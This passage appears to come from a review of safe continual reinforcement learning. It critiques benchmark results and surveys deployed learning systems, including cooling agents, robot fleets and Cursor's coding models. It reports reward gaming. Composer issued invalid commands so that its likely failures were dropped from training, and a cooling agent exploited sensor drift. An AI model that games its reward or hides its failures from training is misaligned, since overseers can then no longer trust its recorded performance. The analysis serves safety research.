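No algorithm combined a high success rate with a low cost. The low forgetting scores of PPO-Lag and Safe EWC are weak evidence of retention, because an agent can't forget a task it never learned. CPPO-PID's score of −0.618 is even less informative, because the calculation divides by an improvement of almost zero.

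Coursey and colleagues judge that Safe EWC offered the best trade-off between success, forgetting and safety. The results for the separate tasks make that hard to accept:

| Algorithm | Tap: success | Cost | Button: success | Cost | Drawer: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 90% | 289,831 | 100% | 4,296 | 77% | 42,504 |
| CPO | 65% | 106,108 | 100% | 8,388 | 90% | 91,957 |
| Safe EWC | 3% | 16,750 | 39% | 42,172 | 0% | 16,121 |

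Safe EWC had a low cost on the tap and the drawer, where it almost never succeeded. On the button, the only task where it succeeded more than occasionally, its average cost was five times that of CPO and almost ten times that of PPO, which isn't trained to avoid the mug. This is possibly because an arm that has learned to press the button well passes the mug without touching it, while a half-trained arm keeps hitting it. The costs vary too much between runs for the exact ratios to be reliable, but they don't suggest that Safe EWC was safer on this task.

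The settings may explain some of the failures. Safe EWC used the same penalty of 5 on the arm as on the runners, although a step can have a cost of 90 on the arm, compared with 1 on the runners. A mug lying flat therefore reduced the reward by 450 at every step. Ray and colleagues described this difficulty with fixed penalties.

The limit of 25 may also have been far too strict. Coursey and colleagues kept it for the arm because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed acceptable, but they describe CPO as limiting cumulative cost. If the limit applies to the undiscounted total over a 500-step episode, the mug can tilt by only 0.05 degrees on average, and a single step at 25 degrees reaches the limit. This could be why PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID hardly ever completed a task.

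### Violations after a task change

When the arm switched from the tap task to the button task, CPO's cost jumped, although the safety rule was still to keep the mug upright. The cost jumped again when the button task returned, even though CPO had learned to press the button in every run. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets to satisfy the constraint when the reward changes.

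CPO learns movements that reach the tap at an acceptable cost, but it doesn't store the rule "do not tip the mug" separately from the rest of its policy. When the target changes, the reward favours new movements, and CPO's estimates of their cost come mostly from experience with the old ones. Similarly, a warehouse robot that has learned a safe route to one loading bay hasn't necessarily learned a safe route to another, even if the limit on near misses stays the same.

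The first jump may therefore be due to exploration rather than forgetting, because CPO had never pressed the button before and so had no safe way of pressing it to forget. The second jump is better evidence of forgetting. Researchers could distinguish exploration from forgetting by pausing learning just after a change, putting the arm back on the old task and measuring its cost there. If the cost is still low, the arm has not forgotten how to do the old task safely.

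Safe EWC's cost did not jump in the same way. The agent may have retained what it learned about the constraint, or it may have made little attempt to reach the button. Coursey and colleagues themselves suggest that it prioritised safety over performance. Their recommendation that future methods store safety constraints explicitly is sensible either way, because EWC preserves whatever behaviour earned reward, which covers safety only if the reward includes it.

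### An ablation that changed nothing

Coursey and colleagues also tried a version of Safe EWC that adds five times the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. On the cheetah, this version had a reward of 2,036.6 ± 555.9, normalised forgetting of 0.242 and a total cost of 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4. These figures are identical to those for PPO+EWC, which has no cost penalty.

They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms in the loss. But a weak penalty would still have changed the results slightly, whereas we would expect identical figures if it had no effect. Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change if that weight changed. A cost that the simulator has already recorded is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss raises the loss by the same amount whatever the weights are. Its gradient is therefore zero, and runs with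 the same random seeds would come out the same. To affect training through the loss, the penalty has to multiply something that depends on the weights, such as the probability of the costly action, as it does in PPO-Lag. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the reward is a better place for the penalty.

### Two earlier studies

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, had already compared CPO, PPO+EWC and Safe EWC on the cheetah and the ant. Their overall conclusions were similar, but the study gives less independent support than it seems to. CPO's costs and rewards on the ant match the 2026 figures to the rounding, so both papers probably report the same runs. The cheetah results do differ, and on one task they reverse the order of the algorithms:

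| Total cost with the front leg missing | CPO | Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 630 ± 299 | 17 ± 20 |
| 2026 | 39 ± 39 | 359 ± 613 |

The 2026 study used different settings, which may explain the reversal. If so, the choice of settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The two studies' results for EWC also differ. In the 2025 study's preliminary tests, EWC reduced forgetting compared with plain PPO at every penalty strength tested, but a stronger penalty did not always reduce it further. In the 2026 study, PPO and PPO+EWC had the same score on the cheetah.

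In the 2025 study, the researchers removed whole legs because, when they changed only the robot's mass or friction, the agent could learn a single policy that worked in every condition and didn't need continual learning. Many real changes, including wet floors and heavier loads, are changes in friction and mass. If a single policy can handle all of them safely, robust reinforcement learning may be enough.

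Bou Ammar and colleagues published their safe lifelong method in 2015. Each task's policy parameters are α = Ls, where L holds the shared components and s sets how much of each the task uses. The safety constraints are linear limits, Aα ≤ b. After each batch of data, the method updates the parameters without the constraints, then moves them to the nearest permitted values under a suitable measure of distance. For example, if the robot learns to brake at 1.2 metres but the rule requires at least 1.5, the method sets the distance to 1.5. Bou Ammar and colleagues prove that regret relative to the best fixed parameters that meet the constraints is of order √R after R rounds.

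The method was tested on a weight on a spring, a cart balancing a pole and a simulated quadrotor drone, with ten versions of each. On the quadrotor, it reached permitted parameters after one batch of data, while standard policy gradient learning needed 545 batches and an earlier lifelong method needed 510. The comparison favours this method because the researchers specified the permitted region in advance and the method moves its parameters into that region by design, while the other two algorithms had no information about the region. The test shows that this correction works, but it doesn't show whether the drone avoids crashes.

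In practice, someone would have to know which parameters are safe for every new task, but this is usually what the agent has to find out. The constraints also cover only tasks the agent has already seen. In these experiments, a batch was 50 runs of 150 steps, so an agent could take 7,500 steps in a new task before its first correction.

### Tests on physical robots

All these results come from simulators, although Bou Ammar and colleagues used a drone model that engineers had checked and used to control real drones. Coursey and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Ganie and Jagannathan for formations of mobile robots, but note that its tests covered limited environments and did not measure safety or continual learning.

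Several physical experiments have each tested only part of the problem. Holzapfel and colleagues' drone had no earlier tasks to remember, Li and colleagues did not deliberately change their robot arm's environment, and Iten and colleagues' car had no safety constraint.

The amount of experience these algorithms need is a serious obstacle. The simulated cheetah takes 20 steps per second, so a million steps would take a physical robot about 14 hours, and the full sequence of eight tasks would take more than four and a half days nonstop. Running all eight algorithms five times each would take about six months, even if the robot never broke down.

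### What a more telling benchmark would need

Coursey and colleagues say that many standard tasks are too easy to test continual learning, while the arm may be too hard for current methods. Besides the right difficulty, a useful benchmark needs changes that make a previously safe policy dangerous, such as a floor that gets slippery while the robot can still drive at full speed. It must also require a minimum level of success, so that an agent cannot get a good safety score by doing nothing.

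Forgetting should be measured in cost as well as reward. Suppose the warehouse robot causes 1 near miss per shift at the end of one summer and 4 at the start of the next, while still delivering 8 parcels. Its forgetting score would be zero, even though its near misses are now twice its limit of 2. Coursey and colleagues include a limit on past tasks' cost in their definition of the problem, but none of their scores separately measures whether cost has risen when an old task returns. They could easily add this measurement, because they already test reward at the same moment. A benchmark should also score positive violation instead of total cost, so that a method isn't penalized for cost within its limit.

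Harm during adaptation should be measured separately. Tomashevskiy's July paper plots the probability of a violation against the time since the last change, which is more informative than a total for the whole run. But the changes have to be far enough apart. Even in that paper's slowest setting, the traffic switched about once every 100 steps, so a window of 1,000 steps contained about ten switches. Some changes should also be unannounced, and some should be of a kind that the agent did not meet in training, as in one of the test conditions for LILAC+.

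The experiments also need more runs. On the button task, CPO's cost had a mean of 8,388 and a standard deviation of 14,744, so with five runs the standard error is almost 80 per cent of the mean. Reducing it to 20 per cent would take about 77 runs. At 12 to 14 hours per run, that is roughly 1,000 hours of computing for one algorithm.

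## Which systems in use learn continually under safety constraints

COSRL requires a system to learn from its own actions, while in use, with no fixed end and under an explicit safety constraint. Very few systems that have been described first-hand come close to meeting these four conditions. The agent that cools Google's data centres may meet them all, but the published account is too brief to confirm it. A similar agent cooled other buildings, but only in three-month trials. Learning robots and coding assistants get new policies more often, but they have no separate safety constraint.

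### Cooling buildings and data centres

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that ran the water-cooling plant of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Its reward was the negative of the energy it used. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, such as a maximum water temperature. Every five minutes, the agent went through four steps:

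1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action constraints.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the sensor readings that each combination would lead to.
3. It discarded any combination whose predicted readings, plus a margin for disagreement between the networks, broke a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions, it explored by favouring settings that were uncertain but promising.

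The agent therefore explored only among settings it predicted to be safe. The action constraints always held, but the sensor constraints held only if the predictions were right. Engineers retrained the networks every day. The agent used 9 per cent less energy than the existing rule-based controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it met the sensor constraints about as often. If the agent broke a constraint by too much or found no permitted action, the rule-based controller took over automatically, and a person had to switch the agent back on.

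The constraints sometimes conflicted, so that no settings satisfied all of them, and sometimes ruled out actions that the old controller took. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. The engineers and managers had to relax some constraints during the trials.

The networks also learned to ignore the agent's actions. The old controller had used the same settings so often that its logs didn't show what other settings would do, and the networks could predict energy use well from the other measurements alone. Their average error was therefore low, but they were useless for choosing actions. Part of the solution was to train only on the new agent's data, even though the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

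Sensors drifted too. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller (a refrigeration unit) read 2°F higher than the main sensor, whose reading was not allowed to exceed 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but if the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was 2°F too warm while the agent's records showed no violation.

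Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the earlier agent in Google's data centres. It also acts every five minutes and discards actions whose results it can't predict confidently. The data centre's own control system then checks each action against a second set of constraints, and operators can take over at any time. Energy savings grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to the growing amount of data, but they don't separate its effect from the weather's or say how often the model was updated.

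*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom work at DeepMind and Google, answer much of that doubt by calling their own reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one in the data centres.

Systems that learn continually under safety constraints are still rare in practice. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as in its early stages. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre, but with an agent that learned offline.

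### Fleets of robots

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy for 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, brewed tea and packed shoes. The robots sent recordings of their runs to a central computer, which released a new version of the policy after every 50 training steps. Each robot fetched the new version between runs, so its policy didn't change during a run. People corrected the robots when needed. After four hours, the average score on the eight tasks was 95 per cent, compared with 88 per cent after offline training alone.

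The published algorithm sends each version to the robots without testing it first. The reward is 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet of up to 96 robots that learn by imitating their own successful runs. When a run fails, the method takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end, finds similar moments in successful runs, and trains more on what the robots did in those moments. In a phone-packing task, this raised the number of successful trials from 95 to 118 out of 120. Faults such as a lost connection or a flat battery interrupted one of the robots every 22 minutes on average, but the others kept working.

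People still labelled every run as a success or a failure and reset the scene afterwards. If a robot nearly hits someone and then packs the phone correctly, the run counts as a success and its actions become examples to imitate, unless the definition of success rules out near misses. Failed runs only affect which successes the robots practise, so the policy never learns directly that a particular action was dangerous.

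### Coding assistants

Cursor, a code editor, has two models that learn from the people who use them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how one of them, Tab, learns when to suggest an edit. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should suggest an edit only when p is above 25 per cent.

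This works like a fixed Lagrange multiplier, since the model gains 1 for each acceptance and loses 0.25 for each suggestion, accepted or not. The penalty doesn't rise if rejections become too common, so it is not a constraint. It still had the intended effect. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If that rise is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the suggestions the new model left out would have been rejected.

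Composer, Cursor's other model, edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version about every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it, then releases the update if it isn't significantly worse than the previous version. In a live comparison, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code.

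Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards, one of which was to issue invalid tool commands. Cursor originally discarded any example containing such a command, so the model avoided the negative reward that an ordinary attempt at a hard task often earned. Training therefore increased invalid commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as negative.

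Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, it would have edited code far less often. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring the model in use, then changed the reward.

Cursor's approach is unusual, as Jain notes that most other providers release a new model only every few months. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data, the data from real use. It also presents the opposing view that a model with a long enough working memory may not need to update its weights.

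| System | In regular use | No fixed end | Explicit safety constraint | Time between updates | Check before an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building cooling | During trials | No, three months per site | Yes | One day | Tests of predictions for new models |
| Google's data centres | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues' robots | No, an experiment | No, four hours | No | 50 training steps | None in the algorithm |
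| Cursor Tab | Yes | Yes | No | 1.5 to 2 hours | Not stated |
| Composer | Yes | Yes | No | About 5 hours | A set of tests |

### Updating in batches or at every step

As far as the accounts show, all these systems learn in batches, so engineers can test each version before release. The warehouse robot, for example, is retrained every night. For the model behind its Copilot edit suggestions, GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month and tests each one offline, with its own staff and in a live comparison.

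OpenClaw-RL, a research framework from Princeton, comes closer to learning at every step, which leaves no time for such tests. It answers one request, scores the previous answer and updates the model's weights in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*.

A system that learns in batches can't adapt to changes between updates. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so each version handles about 25 to 33 million before the next one replaces it. But learning at every step wouldn't necessarily help. Jackson and colleagues report that users' responses are so noisy that Composer needs large batches to make progress, so a single response would be weak evidence of whether conditions had changed.

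The cooling systems handle this gap by combining a policy that learns slowly with checks that run at every step and don't learn. If a pump fails, the old controller can take over within minutes, long before the next retraining. Tab's safeguard is simpler: a suggestion has no effect until the programmer accepts it. Composer runs commands itself, so it can do damage that a later complaint may not undo.

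Tests run between updates can also go out of date. Luo and colleagues tested whether their networks had learned facts about the plant taken from experts and old data, for example that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low but less when it is high. The demand level at which a second chiller starts to save energy depends on the chillers' efficiency, which falls as dirt builds up and jumps when someone cleans them. After such a change, a correct new model could fail the test while an outdated one passes.

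Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss a gradual decline. If a test ignores any drop of less than 1 per cent, a measure could fall by 18 per cent over 20 releases, or about four days at Composer's pace, without any release failing the test. Comparing every release with a fixed earlier version as well would catch this.

Rare accidents are harder to test for. A robot that completes 120 trials without an accident could still have an accident rate of up to about 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 accident-free trials, which a large fleet could complete. The 96 robots in the phone-packing task each finished a run about every four minutes, so together they could complete 3,000 runs in just over two hours. But those trials would cover only the conditions at the test site, and any accidents would happen to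 real robots.

### Where the constrained MDP fits poorly

The constrained MDP suits cooling fairly well because sensors measure most of the relevant harm every five minutes and managers can set a limit for each reading. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get managers to quantify how bad a violation was, which supports using thresholds instead of penalties. One of their temperature limits depended on several other measurements and on values the managers could change, so it was an adjustable constraint in Tomashevskiy's sense.

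A CMDP fits a coding assistant less well than a robot overall, although its use of averages fits better. Tab handles millions of separate requests, so an average over many runs has a clear meaning. But a CMDP also assumes the agent can observe the cost at each step, which a coding assistant may not be able to do. If Composer writes code with a security flaw, the user may be satisfied and leave the edit in the code, which Cursor counts as a good sign. If an attacker found the flaw 30 days later, Cursor would already have replaced the model 144 times at one release every five hours, and someone would have to trace the flaw back to one edit by an old version.

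A CMDP also assumes that the agent can't choose whether its costs are recorded. Composer's broken commands violated that assumption by removing its likely failures from the training data. If Cursor had measured a safety cost on the same data, the average cost could have fallen without any improvement in safety.

Averages can also hide serious harm at this scale. A limit of one harmful suggestion per million requests would still allow Tab about 400 a day. That may be acceptable if most are minor bugs, but not if one deletes a company's database. Designers could weight worse outcomes more heavily, but they would then have to decide how many minor bugs are as bad as one lost database.

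Designers could also have a second model score each answer for safety, which would give the CMDP a cost at every step. OpenClaw-RL already uses a model to rate each action as good, bad or neutral, but it uses the rating as a reward. A constraint on safety scores would limit the harm that the second model detects. If that model can't detect a new kind of attack, the agent could stay within the cost threshold while its code becomes less safe.
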